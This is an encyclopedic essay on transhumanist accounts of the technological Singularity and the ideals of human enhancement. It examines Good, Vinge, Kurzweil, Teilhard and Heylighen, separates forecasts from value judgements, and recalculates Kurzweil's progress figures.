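# Transhumanist accounts of the technological Singularity and the ideals of human enhancement they assume

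## What the Singularity, transhumanism and enhancement mean

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence, or extremely fast technical change, transforms human life beyond present understanding. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic limits of human biology, such as ageing and limited intelligence. The Singularity is a prediction, whereas transhumanism is partly a view about what people ought to do. Each idea has its own history, but many writers hold both. Some transhumanists describe the Singularity as the moment when people, joined to machines and to one another, escape the limits of biology, and they generally expect the result to be an improvement. Critics object that such accounts present a disputed ideal of the better human, or a disputed picture of evolution, as a forecast.

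### Three senses of "Singularity"

Writers use "Singularity" for several different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of artificial intelligence, sorted them in a short essay (2007) for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he founded. He grouped them under accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and gave each group a fairly modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

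The core claim of accelerating change is that advances in technology speed up further advances, which makes the recent past a poor guide to the future. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date inventions in advance. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and the best-known advocate of this view, holds in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, so each century should bring about a thousand times as much progress as the one before. Kurzweil puts the twentieth century at about twenty years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first at about 20,000. This calculation depends on the large assumption that progress comes in units that one can count and double.

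The event horizon account of the Singularity holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that the world that follows will differ from ours in kind. The strong version adds that no one of merely human intelligence can predict anything about that world. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess as well as it does. But the example supports only a weaker claim, because a poor player who cannot guess a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

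The standard example of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician Good (1965). His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than its human makers could, including one better than itself. Good expected this process to run away and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would then never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine would tell them how to control it. The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats this as the basic argument and observes that many people now use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion.

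Good's reasoning supports one round of improvement. Whether improvement continues depends on how much each advance helps produce the next. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of similar size, so that the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …. If *k* is 0.9, the total stays below 10 and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements, and only physical limits end the growth. The strong claim is that *k* exceeds 1, as in a supercritical nuclear chain reaction. Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes runaway growth that needs AI to improve only software from growth that also needs it to improve chip technology, and from growth that needs it to improve chip production as well.

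Yudkowsky drew these distinctions to show that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, extending the present curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, means predicting events that are unpredictable according to the horizon claim. It also assumes a pace that an intelligence explosion would disrupt. Finer divisions are possible, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about the long-term future of AI, mentions nine overlapping theories.

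### How the word came into use

The idea of runaway technological progress is older than the term "Singularity". Fisher and Severini point to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The term "singularity" goes back to *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of Ulam's friend, who was one of the founders of game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalls a conversation with him about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers, including Kurzweil, quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam only summarises the conversation and does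 not say which of them chose the word. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. It comes directly after von Neumann's remark that people might one day lose interest in science, so the first recorded "singularity" appears next to a worry about what human beings will value.

Seven years later, Good proposed a mechanism, which he called an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it and claimed that the survival of the human species depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

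Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, brought the word and the mechanism together. The earliest citation under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is his January 1983 article in *Omni* magazine, which compares the coming change to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. Vinge recalled in 2001 that he had first used the term on a panel in 1982. In his fullest statement, a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium titled *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he expects superhuman intelligence to arrive by one or more of four routes, only one of which is a stand-alone thinking computer. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, the future would hold only a glut of technical riches. He asked how bad the period after the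 Singularity could be, answered "pretty bad", and named human extinction as one possibility.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil redefined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He sees it as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology, and as the start of the fifth of six epochs in the history of the universe. He uses the word as a metaphor. In mathematics, a quantity that grows as 1/(*T* − *t*) has a singularity at time *t* = *T*, where it becomes infinite. An exponential curve has no such point, and Kurzweil grants that his growth rates stay finite, but he expects them to look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced themselves. The word has since entered business talk, and in July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the Singularity.

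### Transhumanism, and where it met the Singularity

Transhumanists usually trace their name to the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO and a supporter of eugenics. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, Huxley wrote that the human species can transcend itself as a whole if it wishes, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He proposed to achieve this through education, a better social environment, a policy on population growth and techniques of spiritual development. The essay does not mention computers or runaway technological growth. The anthropologist Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, finds the omission striking because Huxley and his circle speculated a good deal about future machines in other work.

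Other people added the technology. Farman traces the vocabulary through Robert Ettinger, who promoted freezing the dead for later revival and wrote of "transhumanity" in 1972, and the futurist FM-2030, whose *Are You a Transhuman?* appeared in 1989. In 1988 Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow. An institute, conferences and a busy mailing list followed. Members of this circle called themselves Extropians, after a word invented as the opposite of entropy, and More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its present sense. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to give transhumanists of all political views a common organisation and more academic respectability.

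The two histories joined among the Extropians during the 1990s. The first meeting is hard to identify, but a well-documented one took place in 1998, when the economist Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea, including More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Good. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and the discussion continued publicly on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September. In a message that Hanson (1998) passed on to the list, Vinge reduced his thesis to two claims. He held that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than any before. He added that the shape of the post-human world was "not at all specified or restricted". He offered no ideal, although he was addressing the most committed transhumanists of the day.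 Seven years later, Kurzweil's book presented the forecast and the hope to a wide public as a single story.

Expecting the Singularity and supporting transhumanism do not require each other. Vinge expected the Singularity and feared it. Huxley wanted humanity to transcend itself but predicted no Singularity, and many later transhumanists have wanted longer lives and better memories while doubting that progress in AI would bring a sudden break. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, finds a related split in how the word "Singularity" is used. In Eden's view, careful accounts all combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but some concern machines that surpass people and others concern posthumans, beings with at least one basic capacity far beyond any that unaided humans can have. Readers cannot tell from the word alone which is meant, even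 though writers tend to treat the machines as a grave threat and the posthumans as a triumph.

### Two definitions of enhancement

In his version of the Singularity, Kurzweil hopes for human enhancement. An enhancement is a change to a person meant to raise a capacity or improve a life beyond what restoring health requires. Glasses that correct poor sight are a treatment, while a drug that keeps a healthy person alert for two nights running is an enhancement. Radical enhancement raises a capacity far beyond the highest level any human has reached, for example by extending lifespan to five hundred years.

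The "or" in that definition joins two competing definitions of enhancement. On the functional definition, a change enhances someone if it improves a capacity such as memory or strength. On the welfarist definition, a change enhances someone if it makes their life likely to go better in their circumstances. Some welfarists reject the distinction between enhancement and medicine, because curing a disease also makes a life go better.

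The functional and welfarist definitions often agree, because people generally do better with a capacity than without it. They conflict in the case of a soldier who takes a drug that makes forgetting impossible. Afterwards he can recite any page he has read, but he also relives a friend's death every night in full detail. His memory works better than any healthy person's, so on the functional definition the drug has enhanced him. If the distress outweighs the benefit of perfect recall, the drug makes his life worse, so on the welfarist definition it has harmed him.

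Forecasts of the Singularity mostly concern functions such as speed, storage and lifespan, and it takes a further argument to show that improving them would make life better. The word "enhance" makes the need for that argument easy to miss. According to the publisher's description of Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), people will connect their brains to AI by 2045, "enhancing our intelligence a millionfold". As a claim about function, this could in principle be checked by measurement. Most readers will also take it as good news, but the description gives no separate reason to think it is.

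### Describing, forecasting and evaluating

A description is about how things are, a forecast is about how they will be, and an evaluation is about how good or bad they are. People can test a description by looking, and a forecast by waiting or by examining the grounds for it. These methods don't settle an evaluation, which requires argument about what matters. Fisher and Severini deliberately separate forecast from evaluation, asking first whether AI will transform society and then whether the change will help or harm.

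Early in his 2005 book, Kurzweil remarks that signals in the brain are several million times slower than electronic circuits and that the body is frail and needs constant upkeep. The Singularity, he writes, "will allow us to transcend these limitations of our biological bodies and brains". In this one sentence he describes human bodies and brains as having these limits, predicts that a Singularity will come and that people will then no longer have them, and presents the change as a gain. The evaluation lies mainly in the verbs, since "allow" implies that people would want the change and "transcend" means to rise above. "After the Singularity we will no longer have these features" would predict the same event without praising it.

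Critics who say that an account "smuggles in" a value mean that it depends on a hidden value premise, a claim about what is good that the argument needs but does not state. Suppose someone argues that human thought is slow and human life is short, that merging with machines will make thought fast and life as long as anyone likes, and that the merger will therefore make better human beings. The conclusion follows only with the added premise that faster thought and longer life make a human being better. That premise may well be true, but the critics object that readers who accept the facts and the forecast have accepted it too, without having had the chance to question it.

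An author who states a value openly is not smuggling it in, however contentious it may be. When Huxley calls human life so far "a wretched makeshift", he has just listed poverty, disease, overwork, cruelty and oppression as his reasons, so anyone who disagrees knows what to dispute. Yet he ends the same essay by promising that humanity will be fulfilling "its real destiny", which makes a choice sound like a fact about the future. Similarly, Kurzweil calls the Singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian", but two pages later he says its most important implication is that technology will far exceed "what we regard as the best of human traits". Such loaded words do not prove that an author has smuggled in a value, because they may be shorthand for an argument made elsewhere. The question is therefore whether writers on the Singularity argue for their ideal of the better human or presuppose it.

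## The Singularity as minds joined by networks

In his 1993 paper, Vinge describes four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks might "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman being. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent themselves. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady progress of hardware over the previous few decades.

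### Amplifying human intelligence

In 1993, Vinge wanted networks and interfaces to be taken as seriously as AI projects, which were what people usually had in mind when they talked about superhuman intelligence. He used the term "intelligence amplification" for reaching superhuman intelligence by linking people to computers and networks, and he thought this was very likely much easier than pure AI. Someone who adds to a human mind starts with the hardest problems already solved, and does not have to work out what a mind is and then reproduce all of it, as someone building one from nothing would. Vinge also mentioned a speculative precedent from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that life began as an accessory to growing crystals. On that theory, life later did without the crystals, so if people correspond to the crystals, it is a precedent for replacing them as much as for improving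 them.

The argument shows at most that the early steps are easier. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, but few people would have called that person superhuman. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. Faster tools may likewise speed up a person's thinking without making it different in kind.

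Computer science departments could have started most of Vinge's proposed projects immediately. He wanted programs that let people use their intuition to guide a computer's search for the best solution, and art that combined a computer's graphics with a person's taste. He thought decision-support software was too much like an oracle, and that users should guide the program as much as it informed them. He also suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but he saw little work on what a person and a program could do together. He hoped tournaments would encourage that work, as they had for chess-playing machines.

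Other projects joined people to one another. Vinge proposed treating a team on a local network as a "combination organism", with software that would keep the group focused on its task and separate members' expertise from their egos. He restricted this proposal to teams with a common job, and warned that in a political meeting the same software would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules. He thought the largest project, the Internet, might bring about the Singularity before anything else on his list. He believed that computer systems would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups where administrators helped one another.

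Vinge also considered direct links to the nervous system. He thought a link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. At eight bits per letter, that is about two words a second, close to the pace of speech. Surgeons might not have to place such a link very precisely, because the brain could learn to use it. Tapping into the optic nerve might provide about 1 megabit per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of the visual system and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new channel of that capacity to the existing senses would be harder still. He did not expect that simply implanting a grid of receivers would work, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around the grid.

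### From bandwidth to the self

Vinge expected strongly superhuman beings to exchange thoughts at varying speeds, some far higher than speech or writing allows. He asked what would happen once pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Readers can reconstruct his reasoning from bandwidth to selfhood, though he did not set out every step.

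Thoughts in one head affect each other quickly and in great detail, but they reach other heads only through slow channels such as talk. This helps make it obvious where one person stops and another begins. Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, have a link between their brains as fast as the connections within them. Ben can then use Ana's memory of how a bridge failed as readily as his own memories. They might copy the memory so that both keep it, or pool their thinking for an afternoon and then separate. If the speed of exchange marks the boundary of a self, Ana and Ben can be more or less one mind, because speed comes in degrees. Vinge suggested only that there might be rules for telling self from others by this speed.

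But speed alone seems a poor test of whether two minds have become one. Two computers can exchange files very quickly and still run different programs for different owners. To become one mind, Ana and Ben would presumably also have to share aims and make decisions together, which a fast link would allow but not cause. Vinge's embryo experiments also suggest that a fast link is not enough, since they assume that a brain has to develop around a connection before it can make full use of it. Whether Ana would survive a complete merger is a separate philosophical question.

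Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove safer than AI because it lets people take part in the change. By the end of his paper, he was sure only that it might give them more options. One of his readers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person. Vinge added that even a more equal outcome, in which the Internet wakes up along with all of humanity, could look like a nightmare.

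Vinge then imagined the best case, in which human beings become their own successors, treat unaltered people kindly, and live as long as the universe allows. He thought a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". Growth would prevent this, but he wondered what fellow-feeling the mind could then have with the person it had once been.

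Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds with only thin links between them. For example, if Ana promises to repay a loan and then merges half of her memories and plans with Ben's, it is unclear who owes the money. Vinge still expected some ethics to apply, and offered as a hint a rule he attributed to I. J. Good, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them.

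Vinge adds two values to his forecast, closeness between minds and deeper understanding. He imagines a place "where we can truly know one another and understand the deepest mysteries". He openly presents this as a hope, and says that from another angle the same future looks a lot like his worst case. He argues less carefully when he writes that much of what people value need never be lost, giving knowledge, memory and thought as examples. Someone who cares most about a marriage, or about keeping their thoughts private, would choose different examples.

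### Teilhard's noosphere

The idea of a single mind made of many people is older than the Internet. The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held that evolution makes living things both more complex and more conscious. He expected this to continue in the "noosphere", a layer of thought and communication that surrounds the earth as the biosphere does. Birx (2015), in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, counts this link between complexity and consciousness among Teilhard's four main ideas, along with an all-pervading spirit, critical thresholds in evolution and a future "Omega Point", at which minds converge in God. In his 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*, Teilhard says that his scientific account is not meant to replace the theological account of human destiny.

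Readers disagree about whether Teilhard de Chardin was a transhumanist. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, calls him "almost surely the first" to discuss technological progress accelerating to a Singularity. The theologian Ilia Delio, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*, replies that he wanted to deepen the biological process of life, not escape its limits through technology.

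The ideal Teilhard assumes is union. He observes, in a passage quoted in Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), that it becomes harder every day "for us to act or think otherwise than collectively". Teilhard welcomed this, though many people would take it as a warning, because he believed that people become more fully persons through collective unity, according to organism.earth's *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, an online collection of his essays. The observation does not support this belief. It takes a separate argument to show that people who find it hard to think alone are growing as persons rather than losing their independence.

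Some of Teilhard's successors tried to make the forecast more scientific by comparing numbers. They reasoned that the brain has about ten billion neurons and the earth would soon have about ten billion people, so a new level of mind was near. Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels, replies that the brain has closer to a hundred billion neurons. He accuses this whole tradition of wishful thinking, because it assumes that a global brain will appear if people simply communicate more.

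### Heylighen's global brain

Heylighen's own work tries to supply the missing mechanism. He uses "global brain" for the idea that densely connected people and computers come to form one thinking system. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) describes how the web could learn, think and decide without anyone in charge.

The web would learn by a rule from neuroscience that neurons firing in close succession become more strongly connected, with web pages in place of neurons. Whenever someone read page B shortly after page A, software would strengthen the link between them or create a new one, while links that few people used would fade. The web would reorganise itself around its readers' habits without their deliberately training it.

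The equivalent of thinking would be "spreading activation". A question activates a few pages or concepts, and each passes activation to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the link. A concept linked to several active ones receives the sum of what they pass on. When Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen gave their prototype the words "building", "work" and "paper", it produced the right answer, "office", a word they had not entered. Suppose that each of the three words starts with an activation of 1 and that their links to "office" have strengths of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. "Office" then receives 1.5. "Brick" receives only 0.9 if its link to "building" has a strength of 0.9 and it has no link to the other words.

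Heylighen's account of decision-making relied on existing tools. Prices summarise supply and demand, search engines rank a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it, and recommendation systems find people with similar tastes. Better interfaces would then bring individuals into the system. Eventually someone might only have to think that it was time to go home, and software would find the best taxi, send it and pay the fare.

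Heylighen has openly welcomed this future, and in 2007 he called global integration likely, "desirable, and, in fact, inescapable". In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, Heylighen (2002) says that the test of a utopia is whether it makes people happy. In surveys, people are more satisfied in countries with more health, wealth, safety, knowledge, freedom and equality, and he expects the global brain to increase all of these. Markets would waste less, good ideas would spread faster, and countries that depended on one another would have less reason to fight.

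Heylighen argues for the value, but he sometimes relies on the forecast instead. In *Return to Eden* (2013), he describes the Singularity as an explosion of intelligence spread across all people and machines, with practical versions of four divine attributes. This intelligence would know everything needed to solve human problems, be available everywhere, provide any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. He expects all four within a few decades, extrapolating from present trends and evolutionary mechanisms. But a trend towards greater capacities, such as knowledge, availability and productive power, is no evidence of a trend towards better aims.

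Heylighen would reply that evolution rewards cooperation. In *The Third Story of the Universe*, Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024) argue that conflict wastes resources, so selection tends to remove it and favour "synergy", in which the parts of a system do better together than apart. This gives some reason to expect more cooperation, but it does not show that the cooperation will serve everyone, since a well-coordinated army also has synergy.

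### Does more connection bring more understanding?

Networks carry information, but people still have to make sense of it. Heylighen conceded in 2002 that attention would stay scarce however easy messages became to send, because a brain can attend to no more than a few dozen a day. People's understanding therefore depends on how the system selects messages for them. His learning rule selects pages that people habitually read together. If readers of one false rumour regularly move on to another, the rule will strengthen the link between them, just as it would for two sound medical articles.

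In more recent work, he, Beigi and Vidal acknowledge the problem. They write that false, emotional and oversimplified information spreads more easily, and they connect the constant flow of messages with anxiety and despair. Their main example of collective intelligence is the scientific response to Covid, in which researchers working together over the Internet sequenced the virus within months and developed vaccines in record time. They also report that the pandemic set off many conspiracy theories, which led people around the world to doubt that the disease was real. Researchers and conspiracy theorists had much the same Internet, but the researchers also had laboratories, trials and a habit of checking one another's results, which probably explain more of the difference than the speed of their connections.

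Too much contact can make a group less intelligent. Heylighen himself says that if everybody made the same choices, the global brain would be no smarter than a single person. To see why, suppose *n* people estimate a quantity, each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). If the errors are independent, averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error to a tenth. But if everyone has read the same sources and ρ is 0.5, the average of a million estimates is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones.

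This creates a difficulty for Heylighen's account of cooperation. In 2011 he explained how a large society could control "free riders", who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Under what he called "conformist pressure", a majority imposes its beliefs, ideas and morals on a minority. He expected communication technology to extend such cooperation across the globe, but the same pressure would reduce the diversity on which the intelligence of the global brain depends. He could answer that people need to agree only on rules of fair dealing and can differ about everything else, but the pressure he describes is not limited to those rules.

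In 2007 he also expected fast global communication to lead all groups to converge on common standards, helped by basic values that were already universal. Ronfeldt (2025), in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, replies that global networks have had no such effect on values, "quite the contrary", and that separate, competing superorganisms now look more likely to last.

### Does more connection bring more freedom?

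Heylighen argues that an efficient global brain would leave most decisions to its members and encourage them to differ. Many people fear that it would instead resemble the Borg, the *Star Trek* species whose members share one mind and have no will of their own. He bases his argument on a principle from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as there are kinds of disturbance to deal with. No central authority could match the variety of a whole society. Differences among members help even ant colonies, which find more food when some ants leave the established trail.

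This is a good argument against running everything from the centre, but it protects freedom only where freedom is efficient. A delivery company may let its drivers choose their own routes because they know the streets, yet still decide how many parcels they must deliver and what happens if they fall short, so the drivers have no say over the goals of their work.

Heylighen also compares the rules of a connected world to traffic laws. It hardly matters which side of the road people drive on, but they can all travel further and more safely if everyone keeps to the same side. The comparison works well for technical standards, where people mainly want a common rule and care little which one they get. It works less well for capital punishment, Heylighen's example of a moral disagreement between nations, because opponents of execution would not feel freer if every country adopted a policy of executing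 murderers.

Much therefore depends on who makes the rules, as Vinge had warned about software for political meetings. Heylighen expects integration to weaken dictators, governments and corporations, because organisations that depend on one another find it hard to dominate. But he also predicts that global competition will lead to mergers and, in some industries, to worldwide monopolies. A company that owns the only practical means of communication depends on its users as a group but can do without any one of them.

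His reply to the fear of losing control has a similar gap. If people stopped using the network, he wrote in 2002, the global brain would cease to exist. That gives humanity as a whole a way out, but not an individual. In 2007 he expected few people to drop out, because they would lose security, companionship and medical support, and he expected countries that withdrew to fall behind until they came under pressure to return. He takes this as a sign of how much integration offers. It equally shows how much people would lose by refusing, and they would lose more as more of ordinary life moved onto the network. Someone who needed a neural link to hold a job or see a doctor might have far more choices than their grandparents had and still be unable to choose to live without the link.

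## The Singularity as the next stage of evolution

While Vinge and Heylighen start from the links between people, Kurzweil starts from the formation of atoms and treats the merger of human brains with artificial intelligence as the latest step in a process almost as old as the universe. In the online magazine Edge, he describes technology as "a continuation of biological evolution by other means". On this view, people who merge with machines would be continuing a natural process.

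### The six epochs

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to what carries information. In the first, atoms and molecules carry it in their structure. In the second, DNA records the designs that have survived. The third begins when animals develop brains that can recognise and store patterns. In the fourth, humans use abstract thought and opposable thumbs to build technology, and store information in hardware and software. The Singularity begins with the fifth, in which human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy throughout the universe for computation.

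Kurzweil connects the epochs by a rule he calls "indirection", in which each stage produces a new way of handling information that makes the next stage possible. Chemistry led to DNA, DNA to brains, and brains to tools, at an increasing pace. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil estimates that brains grew by roughly one cubic inch every 100,000 years, whereas the computing power that a dollar buys now doubles about every sixteen months. (He had acknowledged in 2005 that intelligence involves more than brain size or computer capacity.) He places humanity today in the fourth epoch and expects the fifth to begin when a computer passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine.

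The rule is plausible as an account of what each stage needed, since no animal could have evolved a brain without some way of inheriting the plan for one. But a stage can be necessary for the next without tending to produce it. Bacteria, for example, have had DNA for billions of years without evolving brains. Kurzweil's evidence for a general trend is his "Countdown to Singularity" chart, but critics dispute his choice of milestones.

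Kurzweil lists all six epochs in the same way, although the first four are history and the last two are forecasts. He also makes a value judgement about the sixth. He titles it "The Universe Wakes Up", writes that "dumb" matter will become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", and calls this the universe's "ultimate destiny". Someone could accept the history and even the forecast, and still prefer that the stars not be converted into computers.

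### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects the later epochs because of the law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolution, first biological and then technological, speeds up exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) begins with positive feedback, in which the better methods produced by one stage are used to create the next. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers design new computers on existing ones, which work out many of the details.

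He turns this feedback into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* is the computing power that a given sum of money buys. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W* and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, so d*W*/d*t* = *kW* and knowledge grows exponentially, as *W*₀e^(*kt*).

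The second assumption is the doubtful one. It implies that doubling computing power always doubles the rate of discovery, however much people already know. If the easy discoveries run out, and knowledge has to quadruple before the rate of discovery doubles, then d*W*/d*t* = *k*√*W*, and in the long run knowledge grows only with the square of time. Kurzweil thinks his equations are, if anything, too cautious, because innovations multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each triple a computer's speed, together they make it nine times as fast. This effect is real, but only evidence can settle whether it outweighs the growing difficulty of discovery.

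Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can improve exponentially for ever. Each "paradigm", or approach to a problem, follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Exponential growth continues because a new paradigm takes over. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still keep the vacuum. By then manufacturers were already using transistors in portable radios, and computer makers could switch to them. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing so far: the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

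Kurzweil argues that as each approach nears its limit, the pressure to find another grows, along with research funding. This explains well why progress in computing did not stop with the vacuum tube. But it relies on people who see the limit coming and pay for an alternative in advance. Natural selection has no foresight, so whatever speeds up biological evolution must work differently. Funding also doesn't guarantee that a successor exists. Airliners fly about as fast as they did in the 1960s, despite heavy spending on supersonic flight. In 2024 Kurzweil states the law of accelerating returns for information technologies. This version avoids the airliner example but gives less support to a claim about evolution as a whole.

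Finally, Kurzweil adds the resources devoted to a technology, *N*, which also grow exponentially because the technology attracts more money and engineers as it becomes more useful. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*, and its solution is "doubly exponential", meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He found this pattern in 49 calculating machines and computers of the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. His appendix also considers equations that would produce a true mathematical singularity, such as d*W*/d*t* = *W*², but he rejects them because matter and energy appear to be finite.

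More recent figures do not show the growth rate still increasing. On a logarithmic graph, ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line and double exponential growth curves upwards. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his line curved. In Science Friday's radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he calls his graph of computing power per dollar since 1939 "an absolutely straight line". His latest doubling time of sixteen months is also longer than the one year he reported in 2001 and 2005. A dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which is fast but ordinary exponential growth.

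### Order and purpose

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, writes that evolution increases "order", which he defines as "information that fits a purpose" and measures by how well the information fits. In the evolution of living things, the purpose is survival, and in a program that evolves strategies for the stock market, it is making money. He distinguishes order from both regularity and quantity of information. The sequence 010101… is regular, but after the first few digits it contains no new information. A recording of radiation from space contains information, but doubling its length adds no order. Greater order can even mean less complexity, as when scientists replace several theories with one simple theory that explains as much.

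Someone therefore has to specify the purpose before anyone can measure the order, and Kurzweil acknowledges that the key to any evolutionary process is "defining the problem". So more order is not necessarily better. A bacterium that evolves resistance to an antibiotic fits the purpose of survival better than its ancestors did, but its resistance makes the patient's infection harder to treat. Kurzweil also writes that asteroid impacts cause chaos at first but end up deepening the order that evolution creates, which means that a mass extinction can count as a contribution to order.

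The definition also makes it harder to treat biology and technology as one continuous process. Kurzweil judges living things by how well they survive, but people judge inventions by how well they serve human purposes. Better contraceptives are an advance by the second standard but a setback by the first, because they prevent reproduction, on which natural selection depends. Kurzweil could reply that each process increases order by its own standard and that both accelerate. That is reasonable, but then calling the merger the next stage of evolution does not show that it is an advance by any standard people hold.

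His account of the "returns" shifts similarly. In 2001 he described them as the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of a process. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he calls them "the valuable products of the process". Engineers can measure speed and cost, but whether the products are valuable depends on who uses them and for what.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

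Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century follows from his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is one "year of progress" per calendar year, the rate after *t* years is 2^(*t*/10). Integrating this over *T* years gives a total of (10/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1), where 10/ln 2 is about 14.4. The total is about 14,800 years for the whole century and about 67 for the first 25 years.

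Both totals are well below Kurzweil's published figures of 20,000 and 100. His figures fit a cruder method that counts every year of a decade at the rate reached by the decade's end. The first decade then contributes 10 × 2 years of progress, the second 10 × 4, and the tenth 10 × 1,024, so the ten decades total 20,460. The first 25 years come to 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. The same method reproduces his figure for the twentieth century and the figure for the next 90 years in a summary of his 2005 talk *Kurzweil's Law*.

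| Period | Continuous growth | Each decade at its closing rate | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 2000 | 14.4 | 20 | about 20 |
| First 25 years | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| First 90 years | 7,400 | 10,220 | 10,000 |
| First 100 years | 14,800 | 20,460 | about 20,000 |

The shortcut inflates the totals for both centuries by about 39 per cent, so it leaves Kurzweil's thousandfold ratio between them unchanged.

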